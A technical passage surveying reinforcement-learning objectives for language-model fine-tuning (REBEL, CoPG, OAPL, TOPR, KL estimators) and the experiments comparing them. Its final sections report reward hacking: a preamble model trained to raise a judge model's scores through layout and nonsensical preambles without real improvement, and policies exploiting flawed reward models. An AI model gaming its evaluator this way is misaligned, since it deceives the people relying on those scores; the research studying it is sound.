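Score centering removes drift by subtracting E_q[g] from the gradient at every position. "Score" here has its statistical meaning, the gradient of a log-probability, not a reward. A baseline equal to the exact expected reward at each position would have the same average effect, but it needs a critic. Score centering needs the generator's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which would take too much storage, so Marek and Ryabinin kept those of the 128 most probable tokens and approximated the rest. This added less than 1% to the running time.

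Experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B progressively lowered the generator's numerical precision. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, even the uncorrected policy gradient trained stably and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When the generator's cache of earlier tokens was also stored in 4 bits, the uncorrected version collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and truncated importance ratios 51%. At the lowest precision, score centering reached 30%, truncated ratios 12%, and every other method less than 5%.

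In tests with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, PPO and DAPO, a GRPO variant with asymmetric clipping, collapsed under quantisation but not when the generator received new weights only every 64 steps. Score centering worked best on data from the old weights when combined with importance ratios, because by itself it still measures the covariance under the generator's distribution. Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made all these mismatches severe and used short responses, as a substitute for much longer runs with milder mismatches.

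They compared these corrections only on REINFORCE with group-centred rewards. A regression anchored at the generator has a similar pull towards the generator. If every response gets the same reward, the regression's loss is lowest when the policy equals the generator, including its distortions. For small mismatches, this pull is β times the drift of a policy gradient with a constant reward of 1, so at β = 0.001 it is a thousandth as strong. It is an open question whether this protects regression methods from coarse quantisation, since the drift from unequal rewards at individual positions remains.

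### OAPL: regression on a lagging model's responses

Ritter and colleagues treat the gap between the two models as part of the problem to solve. Their method, optimal advantage-based policy optimisation with lagged inference policy (OAPL), uses the model that generated the responses as its anchor, π_gen, and minimises

( β · ln(π(y|x)/π_gen(y|x)) − [r(x,y) − V̂(x)] )²,

where V̂(x) is the log-sum-exp baseline of the group. The loss comes from A*-PO, but A*-PO keeps the reference model as its anchor throughout and trains on fresh responses. OAPL works in rounds:

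1. Copy the policy's weights to the generating program.
2. Generate groups of responses and store them with the log-probabilities that this program computed. Meanwhile, train the policy on the stored responses.
3. After L training steps, copy the new weights across, discard the stored responses and start again.

Discarding the responses ensures that each baseline describes a single model. Zhang (2026) shows in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that keeping them causes another problem, because each version of the generator defines its own optimal policy. A policy trained on responses from several versions therefore converges to a compromise that depends on the mix of versions, even if the network could represent any policy.

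In the mathematics experiments, Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 using OAPL with L = 50. The GRPO runs used responses at most one step old, with importance ratios to correct for differences between the two programs. OAPL did better on problems from three 2025 competitions, AIME, HMMT and BRUMO, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts. The comparison averages the best accuracy of each of three runs, so a late collapse does not explain GRPO's lower scores. OAPL also trained stably at L = 100. GRPO was not tested on responses 50 steps old, so the experiment shows that regression on old data can beat GRPO on nearly fresh data, but not how the two compare on data of the same age.

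The programming experiment went further, training for a full pass of about 400 updates before generating new responses. The team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, generated eight responses per prompt, and dropped the prompts without a correct one. After the first pass, they generated new responses to 4,000 prompts and trained on those for four passes. On the LiveCodeBench programming problems, the resulting model matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder, a public model that other developers had trained from the same starting point with a modified GRPO.

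OAPL needed about 200,000 responses and DeepCoder about 650,000, or 580,000 if DeepCoder's shorter early responses count as half. The comparison favours OAPL because Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints on the test problems and used a lower accuracy for DeepCoder than its published 60.6%, which they could not reproduce.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a released model, with a regression loss that Ritter and colleagues list among OAPL's closest relatives. The evidence for OAPL itself comes from research experiments.

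### What regression on old data aims for

A simpler way to learn from stored responses is to raise each one's log-probability in proportion to its advantage A. Sakhi and colleagues show that the squared regression does this with one addition, a penalty on the squared log-ratio d = ln(π(y|x)/π_old(y|x)):

A · ln π(y|x) − (β/2) · d² = −(1/2β) · (β · d − A)² + constant.

Maximising the left side is the same as minimising OAPL's loss. Expanding the square shows this, because A² and A · ln π_old(y|x) do not depend on the policy.

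This form shows that the penalty limits how far the regression shifts probability toward the sampled responses. Without the penalty, weighted likelihood would keep raising the probability of responses with positive advantages, and with only a few samples per prompt it would soon put nearly all the probability on them.

The optimal change in probability, ρ = π/π_old, solves ln ρ + τ · ρ = A/β, the equation from the section on normalising constants, where τ makes the probabilities add up to one. For positive τ the solution is

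ρ = W(τ · exp(A/β)) / τ,

where W is the Lambert function, defined by W(z) · exp(W(z)) = z. The table compares τ = 1 with τ = 0, the ordinary exponential solution, for the same values of A/β.

| A/β | Factor ρ at τ = 0 | Factor ρ at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 7.9 |

The factor is almost the same in both cases for bad responses, but for good ones it grows roughly linearly with the advantage instead of exponentially. Sakhi and colleagues call this pessimism and argue that it explains why training on old data without importance ratios works better than its derivation would suggest.

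The same equation implies that the target is more sensitive to A/β when τ is negative. A small increase in A/β changes ρ by ρ/(1 + τ · ρ) times that increase. For a response with ρ = 9, this multiplier is 0.9 at τ = 1, 9 at τ = 0, and 90 at τ = −0.1.

Sakhi and colleagues extended their test on Qwen3-8B from responses 32 steps old to ones 128 and 256 steps old. With their baseline, the mean reward minus β, the policy reached higher accuracy than with OAPL at every lag and kept its entropy, so its output stayed varied. With OAPL, entropy either collapsed or grew without settling.

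Ritter and colleagues found OAPL stable over 400 updates, which seems to contradict this. However, they used different values of β for the baseline and the penalty, while Sakhi and colleagues used the same value for both. In their mathematics runs, Ritter and colleagues tried penalties of 0.01 and 0.001 with baseline temperatures of 1 and 5. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, those temperatures give baselines of 0.36 and 0.27, close to the mean of 0.25. Both results therefore favour a baseline near the mean, and neither supports estimating the exact normalising constant from a small group at low β.

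### Learning from wrong answers

Wrong answers are a problem in stored data because training keeps reusing them. Plain REINFORCE pushes down the log-probability of a response with reward −1 equally hard in every pass, and a log-probability has no lower limit. On fresh data, this stops once the policy no longer produces the response. Le Roux and colleagues' tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR) gives right answers full weight and multiplies the weight of wrong ones by min(π/μ, 1), where π is the policy and μ is the model that generated the data. The push on a wrong answer therefore weakens as its probability under the policy falls below its probability under μ.

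The table shows the weight on the gradient of a wrong answer's log-probability as the answer becomes less likely. These weights are for a reward of −1, no baseline, a PPO clipping width of 0.2, and β = 0.1 for the squared regression.

| Probability relative to μ | REINFORCE | PPO | TOPR | Squared regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.77 |
| 0.01 | −1 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.54 |
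| 0.0001 | −1 | 0 | −0.0001 | −0.08 |

PPO stops lowering the answer's probability early, while TOPR's downward push weakens in proportion to that probability. The regression keeps pushing hard for much longer, but stops when the probability is 22,000 times lower than the original. If the probability fell further, the regression would raise it again, which TOPR never does.

Le Roux and colleagues generated 16 solutions to each training problem and trained on them for one pass, with no KL penalty. REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its output was degenerate. DPO improved steadily but remained well below TOPR. Training only on correct answers was stable but clearly worse than TOPR. On the harder MATH problems, TOPR nearly doubled the starting model's accuracy. The team left out CoPG because they judged it too similar to DPO and IPO, so the experiments do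 not compare TOPR with squared regression.

They also derived how a baseline affects training on stored data. Subtracting c from every reward adds −c · KL(μ ‖ π) to the loss, so a negative c holds the policy near the data and a positive c drives it away. To make training safe in general, c has to be as low as the worst reward. With rewards of 1 and −1, that means c = −1, which gives wrong answers a weight of zero, so the policy learns nothing from them.

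A baseline also sets how the total weight is split between right and wrong answers. Subtracting the mean reward always splits it equally. TOPR did best when right answers had only 10% to 20% of the weight, and accuracy dropped markedly when they had more than half. Sakhi and colleagues recommend nearly the reverse. With one right answer in four and β = 0.1, their baseline gives the right answer 65% of the weight. The losses differ enough to explain the disagreement, because TOPR's taper makes it safe to weight wrong answers heavily, while a squared regression keeps pushing them down.

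### When the better response loses probability too

A pair loss constrains only the ratio between two probabilities, so both can fall together. When the preferred response's probability falls during preference training, researchers call it likelihood displacement. Le Roux and colleagues note that DPO's objective can improve while the preferred response becomes less probable, provided the other response's probability falls further. REBEL, CoPG and IPO allow this too.

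Shared weights make such falls likely. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step in the direction g_w − g_l changes the better response's log-probability in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l.

This is negative whenever the inner product of the two gradients exceeds the squared length of g_w. Suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 3, and the angle between them is 60 degrees. For a step of size s, the better response's log-probability falls by 0.5s and the worse one's by 7.5s. The gap widens by 7s, so the loss decreases. Two responses that share most of their wording can easily have gradients with a positive inner product.

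GRPO has the same weakness because it also pushes some responses down. According to Marek and Ryabinin, Deng and colleagues found in 2025 that these negative gradients can lower the probability of correct responses. In the TOPR experiments, when right answers had only a small share of the total weight, training lowered the probability of most stored responses, including right ones. Truncated importance sampling did not recover, because it scales the upward push on a right answer by the importance ratio, which is small once the answer has become rare. TOPR keeps that push at full strength and did recover. When right answers had a large share, the two methods performed almost identically.

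Another remedy is to give each response its own target, as NCA, A*-PO and OAPL do. If both log-ratios in a pair fall by 2, a pair loss does not change, but at β = 0.1 each single-response residual shifts by 0.2, which helps push the response's probability back up. At β = 0.001 the shift is only 0.002, so the small penalties in current reasoning experiments give little protection. Fresh samples also help, because they reveal any bad responses that have gained the lost probability.

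A falling probability is not always a problem. In the three-response example, B is better than C, but the optimal policy lowers B from 33% to 26% because A is better still. The fall is harmful only if the probability moves to worse responses, and we cannot tell from the loss on a stored pair where it moved.

A policy can also lose variety among correct responses. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-14B-Base before and after GRPO training on mathematics. The average number of different solution strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Training often raised the share of problems solved in one attempt but lowered the share solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded, both shares rose.

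Ritter and colleagues found that entropy collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL, and that OAPL gained more from additional attempts. Both methods still beat the starting model at every number of attempts up to 256, so a fall in entropy does not by itself mean that a model solves fewer problems.

Cheng and colleagues show that a KL penalty preserves variety in a simplified model with separate choices of strategy and answer. Even a tiny penalty makes training keep the base model's relative probabilities for equally good strategies, whereas training without one keeps only the strategies that were most probable at the start.

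### How far the penalty lets the policy move

For pass/fail rewards, the regularised optimum separates right from wrong answers by a log-ratio gap of 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1 and 1,000 at β = 0.001. A gap of 1,000 is easier to reach in long responses. Over 10,000 tokens it is 0.1 per token, which makes each token about 11% more probable. Ritter and colleagues allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens in their mathematics runs. At the same β, a 100-token response would need a gap of 10 per token, which no ordinary run would reach, so the number of steps and the learning rate would determine where training ends. When the gap has reached 100 at β = 0.001, the residual has fallen only from 1 to 0.9.

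Policy gradient methods also have the difficulty of estimating the KL divergence from samples. With u = π_ref/π for a token, two common estimators are K1 = −ln u and K3 = u − 1 − ln u. Both are correct on average, but K3 is less noisy. A developer can either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss and differentiate it, and the two options give different gradients. The table shows the push on a token's log-probability, in multiples of β, and what Shah and colleagues observed when training two models on mathematics.

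| Estimator and place | Token 100 times rarer than in the reference model | Token 100 times more common | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | +4.6 | −4.6 | Stable |
| K3 in the loss | +99 | −0.99 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | −1 | −1 | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −94 | −3.6 | Collapsed |

K1 in the reward pulls token probabilities back toward the reference model symmetrically. K3 in the loss, which GRPO uses, pulls very hard on tokens that have become rare, but its pull on tokens that have become common never exceeds β. On average, this term minimises the KL divergence in the reverse direction, from the reference model to the policy, one token at a time. K1 in the loss pushes every token down equally, which averages to zero and adds only noise. K3 in the reward pushes tokens that have already become rare down further, which may explain the collapse.

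At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, and 19% higher on physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the relative gains were 16% and 4%. Regression objectives use the log-ratio itself in the residual, so on fresh samples they have the same correct gradient as K1 in the reward.

How much the penalty helps depends on the age of the data. Shah and colleagues got better results with smaller β on fresh responses. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown with asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. These runs were unstable without a penalty, but a penalty of only 0.005 stabilised them if it took one of the two stable forms. None of the four forms gives the exact gradient on old data.

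Zhang derives how the regression family differs from the exact gradient there. Let e be the residual, with the exact normalising constant as its baseline. On responses from a model μ, the gradient of the regularised objective is proportional to

E_μ[(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) · e · ∇ln π(y|x)],

and the regression gradient is the same expression without the ratio. The two agree when π equals μ. Later, a response that has become 100 times more probable gets 100 times the weight in the regularised objective but only its original weight in the regression. A response that has almost vanished still counts fully in the regression.

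Both approaches have the same solution if the network can represent the optimal policy, but otherwise their solutions can differ. The regularised objective minimises KL(π ‖ π*), so it weights errors by how often the policy itself produces a response. The regression minimises the average of ln²(π/π*) over the stored responses, so it can make the policy less accurate on its current output in order to fit responses that it no longer gives.

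REBEL is the pairwise form of this regression. Zhang also derives a token-level version that combines the regression with score centering. It weights each centred gradient by r − β · ln(π/μ), where π/μ is the probability ratio for that token alone. This version needs only one response per prompt and no critic or estimate of the normalising constant, even if the response includes unpredictable output from tools. In general, its target differs from the optimal policy for whole responses. The derivation is exact only if the centering uses the same model that generated the response. Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to future work.

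### Responses missing from the data

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) studies preference fine-tuning in terms of coverage, or how fully the data include the responses that matter. Poor coverage is a serious problem for losses computed on stored pairs, because their built-in penalty applies only to stored responses.

Suppose a reference model gives two ordinary responses to a prompt, B and C, a probability of just under 50% each, and a harmful response, D, a probability of 0.1%. The data contain only B and C, B scores 1 higher than C, and β is 1. The odds of B against C should then be 2.7.

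| Policy | B | C | D | Pair loss | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 73.0% | 26.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.11 |
| Harmful | 7.3% | 2.7% | 90.0% | 0 | 5.9 |

Both policies fit the data perfectly. The regularised objective would penalise the harmful policy by 5.9 for its distance from the reference model, but the pair loss adds no penalty because the data never include D. DPO and IPO also give such policies equal loss. Training need not end at the harmful policy. A network that starts from the reference model often stays reasonable on responses it was not trained on, but this depends on how the network generalises, and the loss does not guarantee it.

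Losses with a target for each response would penalize the harmful policy here, because the probabilities of B and C would both be below their targets. This works because B and C together have almost all the probability. The stored responses to a real prompt usually have a negligible share, so fixing their probabilities barely constrains where the rest goes.

Samples from the current policy would reveal how far it had moved, because the harmful policy would produce D nine times out of ten and D's log-ratio is 6.8. Measuring that distance does not require scoring the samples, so a developer with a fixed set of preference labels can keep training on them and calculate the KL penalty on newly generated, unlabelled responses. If a faulty reward model also gives D a high score, more samples alone will not help, and the penalty has to be strong enough to outweigh that score.

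OAPL limits the same risk by regularly updating the generator. At the start of each round the data come from the policy itself, and coverage worsens only until the next update. Prompts on which the generator never succeeds remain a problem, because there is no good response whose probability the regression can raise. Ritter and colleagues removed such prompts from the first round of their programming experiment.

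## What the experiments on REBEL and contrastive policy gradient found

The first experiments on REBEL and CoPG, from 2024, used models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. The REBEL experiments used newly generated responses for training and compared REBEL with PPO and RLOO. The CoPG experiments used stored responses and compared CoPG only with DPO and IPO, which can also learn from such data.

### REBEL on summarisation

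Gao and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. Each policy started from a model fine-tuned on those summaries and was then trained against a reward model of the same size. GPT-4 compared the policy's summaries with the human ones on 600 test posts, and the win rate is the share of posts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

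PPO, iterative DPO and REBEL all trained on newly generated summaries, while DPO trained on stored human preferences. The first three used a penalty of 0.05 times the log-ratio to the fine-tuned model. The last column in the table gives the average score minus this penalty.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | KL divergence | Score minus 0.05 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | Fine-tuned model | 24.9% | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |
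| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.7% | 0.10 | 29.6 | −1.38 |
| 1.4 billion | Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 1.73 | 29.7 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 billion | PPO | 51.7% | 1.74 | 29.3 | 0.28 |
| 1.4 billion | REBEL | 55.1% | 1.84 | 32.6 | 0.21 |
| 2.8 billion | Fine-tuned model | 28.2% | −0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 | −0.82 |
| 2.8 billion | Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 | 0.97 |
| 2.8 billion | PPO | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 | 1.01 |
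| 2.8 billion | REBEL | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 | 0.99 |

REBEL leads iterative DPO by 7 to 8 points, more than six standard errors at both model sizes. Since only REBEL uses the size of the reward gap, this is the clearest support for regression on scores. However, Gao and colleagues report a search over β only for REBEL.

The lead over PPO is less certain. It is 3.4 points (3.0 standard errors) at 1.4 billion parameters and 2.8 points (2.6 standard errors) at 2.8 billion. With three seeds per method, the usual 5% significance threshold is about 2.8 standard errors, so the lead is narrowly significant at 1.4 billion parameters but falls just short at 2.8 billion. The choice of 600 posts adds uncertainty, although some of it cancels if GPT-4 judges both methods on the same posts.

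REBEL also moved further from the fine-tuned model than PPO did, by a margin well outside the noise. After the KL penalty, PPO scored slightly higher at both sizes, but by less than two standard errors. The two methods therefore solved the regularised problem about equally well, though REBEL ended with a slightly higher score before the penalty and slightly higher KL divergence. During training of the 2.8-billion-parameter models, REBEL had higher scores and higher divergence for much of the run, but the two methods were similar on both measures by the end.

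At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL won 78.1% of comparisons, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points across seeds. Gao and colleagues took most of the figures for competing methods from other papers. Ahmadian and colleagues reported 77.9% for RLOO with four samples per prompt, 74.2% for RLOO with two, and 70.7% for REINFORCE, while a replication study by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reported 77.6% for PPO. REBEL's leads of 0.2 points over four-sample RLOO and 0.5 points over PPO are far too small to show that it is better. Its 3.9-point lead over two-sample RLOO, which generates the same number of responses per prompt, may be partly due to the separate training and evaluation setups. REBEL clearly beat DPO, which Gao and colleagues trained themselves and which won 68.4%.

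The copied figures also show how much a baseline's strength depends on its implementation. PPO was weaker than RLOO in all of Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, but Gao and colleagues conclude from the replication study's result that a well-tuned PPO still beats REINFORCE.

### How much the result depends on β

Gao and colleagues present REBEL as easier to tune than PPO because it adds only one setting, η. They varied η on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and the table converts their values to β = 1/η.

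| β | Win rate | Reward-model score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 55.5% | 1.37 | 10.4 |
| 1.4 | 59.9% | 1.60 | 14.2 |
| 1 | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 1.76 | 16.9 |

REBEL beat PPO's 67.4% only at β = 1. At every other value tested, it also fell below iterative DPO. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 reduced REBEL's score by 7.7 points, more than twice its lead over PPO, so the choice of β can determine which method looks better.

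The last row also doesn't fit the theory. A smaller β makes the target changes in each round larger, so the exact solution would move further from the starting model, yet the KL divergence fell from 29.0 to 16.9. With four passes over each batch, training may stop well before it reaches the larger targets, although that alone does not explain why the policy moved less. The results for the other three values are reported without standard deviations, so an unlucky run is also possible.

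### Time and memory

Gao and colleagues measured running time and peak memory for the 2.8-billion-parameter models on batches of 512 prompts, counting both text generation and weight updates. Among the methods with the highest win rates, REBEL took less time and memory than PPO or four-sample RLOO. PPO updates a critic as well as the policy, and four-sample RLOO generates twice as many responses as REBEL. Two-sample RLOO and iterative DPO used about as much time and memory as REBEL, while DPO and REINFORCE used less.

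These time and memory figures are per batch, so they don't show how long each method needs to reach a given win rate. A method with slower batches could still get there sooner if it learns more from each one. The memory advantage over PPO comes from dropping the critic, so RLOO and GRPO also have this advantage. Four-sample RLOO scores twice as many responses per batch, which a developer could offset by giving it half as many prompts.

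### REBEL on chat models

In a second experiment, REBEL trained the last four layers of OpenChat-3.5, a chat model, with the reward model and prompts that other researchers had used to train Starling-LM-7B-alpha. Those researchers used advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), which also minimises a squared error but takes its targets from estimated advantages. On MT-Bench, OpenChat-3.5 scored 7.69, Starling 7.43 and the REBEL model 8.06.

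AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judging model prefers a model's answer to GPT-4-Turbo's. After a correction for answer length, REBEL's win rate was 17.3% and APA's was 14.7%. Without the correction, APA's was higher, at 14.2% against 12.8%. Gao and colleagues conclude that REBEL is better on both AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, but on AlpacaEval 2.0 this holds only for the corrected rate. The comparison also used only one model from each method, and MT-Bench has only 80 questions. The two models differed by less than one point on each of six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

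The third experiment trained all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model generated five answers to every prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset, and training used the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest. REBEL ran for three rounds, with new answers each time. DPO made one pass over the pairs from the first round. The table includes Arena Hard, which is another set of prompts with an automatic judge, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

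| Model | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | Arena Hard | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% | 22.6% | 22.3 | 8.10 | 51.7 |
| DPO | 44.9% | 41.6% | 34.0 | 8.11 | 51.8 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3% | 41.8% | 34.5 | 8.13 | 51.8 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0% | 48.5% | 30.4 | 8.07 | 50.3 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7% | 48.1% | 30.0 | 8.01 | 49.8 |

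After one round on identical data, REBEL led DPO by 3.4 points on the length-corrected win rate and was barely ahead on the other measures. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 45% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and a single 3.4-point lead is weak evidence. Gao and colleagues attribute the lead to the extra information in the reward gap. They may be right, but β was one millionth in this round, so the run tested a policy gradient weighted by reward gaps rather than a regression that could reach its targets.

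The source of the data mattered much more than the loss. DPO trained on UltraFeedback's original preference pairs reached a length-corrected rate of about 28%, according to other work that Gao and colleagues cite. It reached 44.9% when trained on the model's own answers, labeled by the reward model.

The second round raised the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate by 6.7 points but the length-corrected rate by only 1.7, so much of the gain probably came from longer answers. Arena Hard fell by 4.1 points. The third round changed little, except that MT-Bench and TruthfulQA kept falling. Gao and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted the training prompts. These runs also omitted the second penalty, which kept REBEL close to its starting model in other experiments, so the policy may have begun to exploit the reward model.

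REBEL also trained an image generator to produce pictures of animals that an aesthetic-scoring model rates highly. The generator's scores rose faster at first than with a clipped policy gradient and ended at a similar level. REBEL used a learning rate three times as high, which may explain the faster start.

### Contrastive policy gradient on stored responses

The CoPG experiments used the preference pairs in TL;DR and started from a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on human summaries. Flet-Berliac and colleagues trained a reward model on the same pairs, and it agreed with the annotators on 89.1% of the training pairs and 72.8% of the validation pairs. They then used it to score both summaries in each training pair for CoPG and to choose the winner for DPO and IPO. All three methods therefore learned from the reward model's judgments, which reversed about 11% of the human labels.

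Each method was trained for two passes over the data at each of six values of β. Every 50 steps, the model wrote summaries for 128 validation posts and the reward model scored them. CoPG worked well for β between 0.03 and 0.1, and best at 0.06. At larger values the score rose less because the penalty kept the policy close to the reference model. At 0.01, training became unstable and the score dropped.

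The validation loss, which is computed only on stored summaries, did not show this drop. Flet-Berliac and colleagues conclude that developers need to generate text to evaluate a model even when training doesn't require it. The reward model's score fell, so the drop was not reward hacking.

DPO was about as sensitive to β as CoPG and also became unstable at low values. IPO showed no large drop at any value tested, down to 0.003. The best β was 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO. Flet-Berliac and colleagues repeated these runs and the best CoPG run with 1,024 validation posts for a more precise comparison. CoPG reached higher scores than the other two, and sooner, with IPO second and DPO last.

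Each method was tried with the same number of settings, so this is a fair test of which one raises the score most. But the reward model that supplied the training signal also measured the result, so a policy that exploited its errors would look better. Its rankings differ from annotators' on more than a quarter of new pairs. Flet-Berliac and colleagues say that they treat its scores as the truth for this experiment, and do not claim that optimising them improves summaries. The runs of punctuation in Grinsztajn and colleagues' experiment on the same task showed that a worse summary can get a high score from such a reward model.

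The error bands in the repeated runs measure how much the scores vary with the choice of posts, not with the random seed used in training.

A further experiment on Anthropic's HH dialogue data plotted each response's score against its KL divergence from the reference model. CoPG reached higher scores than DPO and IPO at lower divergence, and DPO tended to have the highest divergence. Flet-Berliac and colleagues chose the β that gave each method its highest final score, so the plot compares policies at different points in training rather than the best trade-off each method could achieve across all values of β.

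Neither experiment includes an on-policy method such as PPO or RLOO, which cannot run as intended on a fixed dataset. But a developer choosing a method can usually generate new responses, and needs to know how much lower the score is when training uses only stored data. Flet-Berliac and colleagues list a comparison on newly generated responses as future work.

### Later use and outside tests

Cohere, where CoPG was developed, later used it to train Command A, a released model. The company's 2025 report, *Command A*, describes CoPG as its method for optimising both reward models and verifiable rewards. The loss accepts two or more responses per prompt from any source, and most of the training used either stored responses or fresh ones from the current policy. CoPG on fresh responses is RLOO, so only the training on stored responses used what is distinctive about CoPG. Its use in Command A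 shows that CoPG works at production scale, but not that it works better than another objective would have.

Lambert lists CoPG among the methods that could allow more asynchronous training, in which text generation and weight updates run separately. Cohere also mentions this possibility, with a store of older responses to reuse in training.

In the closest outside test of CoPG's loss, Sun and colleagues found that the same regression, under the name of squared RPO, did clearly worse than DPO. The conflict with Flet-Berliac and colleagues' results may be partly due to the measures used. Sun and colleagues reported the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge scored the new response higher, whereas Flet-Berliac and colleagues averaged the scores. Large reward gaps dominate a squared loss, so training with it could produce big improvements on some prompts and small losses on many others,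 which would raise the average more than the win rate. The two studies also chose β and training pairs differently.

QRPO did better than REBEL when the two were compared, but it also changed the reward. For mathematics with checked answers, the results discussed earlier come from two close relatives of REBEL, GVPO and OAPL. Both outperformed GRPO, so REBEL could plausibly work for reasoning too. A difficulty is that with pass/fail rewards, most pairs on hard problems contain two wrong answers and so have no reward gap, whereas the continuous scores in REBEL's summarisation runs gave nearly every pair a gap.

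### Higher scores for the same answers

*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* trained a model to raise a judge's scores and then checked whether the answers had improved. Most of the team worked at Cohere, so it is not an independent test of CoPG. The trained model does not answer questions itself. It writes preambles, instructions that another model reads before it answers. Training works as follows:

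1. The preamble model writes two preambles for one question.
2. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, answers the question once with each preamble.
3. A judging model, Command R+, scores both answers from 1 to 10.
4. The CoPG loss fits the log-ratio gap between the preambles to the score gap between the answers.

The team set β to 0.03 and took two gradient steps on each batch of fresh preambles. CoPG is close to RLOO under these conditions, so RLOO would probably have found similar preambles. Training required at most 128,000 calls to the judge, which would cost about $500.

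The table gives the scores on the 160 questions of MT-Bench, averaged over five runs. The first three rows use the judge from training, and the other rows use judges that were not used in training.

| Answering model | Judge | Without preamble | With preamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | Command R+ | 7.29 | 7.93 |
| Command R | Command R+ | 7.83 | 8.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Command R+ | 8.06 | 8.22 |
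| Command R7B | GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 |
| Command R7B | GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.71 |
| Command R7B | Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 |

Scores rose most on mathematics and reasoning, where the judge was given the correct answers. But accuracy on those questions, measured by matching final answers, fell from 45.9% without preambles to 44.2% with them. With only 40 such questions per model, this small fall does not show that the preambles did harm, but it rules out accuracy as the reason for the higher scores. Human experts who did not know which setup produced each answer rated Command R7B's answers 6.22 without preambles and 6.24 with them. Their ratings of Command R+'s answers rose by 0.64.

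The team attributes the higher scores to layout. Answers written with preambles split the reasoning into separate paragraphs with clear headings, and judges may reward that layout whether or not the reasoning is right. Some preambles raised the scores even though they made no sense to a human reader.

Since the effect carried over to three other judges, evaluating a model with a different judge from the one used in training is only a partial safeguard. GPT-4 did not supply REBEL's training scores on TL;DR, but it may share some of the reward model's preferences. Gains on the chat benchmarks are harder to interpret than those on TL;DR, because chat responses can include headings and long explanations, which a 53-token summary has little room for.

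The study shows that a method can successfully optimise the score while people see no improvement. The study included no policy trained with another objective, so it gives no reason to think CoPG is more prone to this than PPO or DPO.

### Over-optimising a flawed reward model

Researchers speak of over-optimisation when further training no longer improves performance or makes it worse, for instance because of reward hacking.

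If two objectives have the same optimum, solving either exactly exploits the reward model to the same degree. In the three-response example, suppose the reward model gives C, the worst response, a score of 4 instead of its true score of 1. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy then produces C 94% of the time, and the average true score drops from the starting policy's 1.83 to 1.09. At β = 5, it produces C only 41% of the time, and the average true score is 1.74. REBEL with a fixed anchor, CoPG and a regularised policy gradient all have these solutions, so β determines how far the true score drops.

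IPO has a different optimum, which limits the effect of a single inflated score. If the reward model supplies the labels and each response is equally common in the data, IPO at β = 0.5 gives C a probability of 56% and reaches an average true score of 1.58. The policy would be the same if the reward model scored C at 40. But this protection depends on β, and when Flet-Berliac and colleagues chose β to maximize the reward-model score, their value for IPO was one-sixth of their value for CoPG.

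In practice, training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and the source of the responses also matters. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how PPO generates responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, receives inflated scores for them, and learns to produce more. In its experiments, PPO did badly for this reason, and DPO, which uses no reward model during training, did better. REBEL has the same risk because it also trains on scores for newly generated responses. When CoPG trains on stored data, the reward model scores only the stored responses, which are often closer to its training data.

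But avoiding fresh responses does not solve the problem. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) summarises experiments from 2024 in which DPO, IPO and a related loss, SLiC, all began to perform worse once the policy moved far enough from the reference model. The decline appeared across model sizes and was often clearer in small models. Versions of these methods that used fresh responses also over-optimised, but they performed better at a given KL divergence than versions trained on stored data. Fresh responses thus help correct the policy's mistakes, although they can also expose it to more of the reward model's mistakes, as in the experiments of Sun and colleagues.

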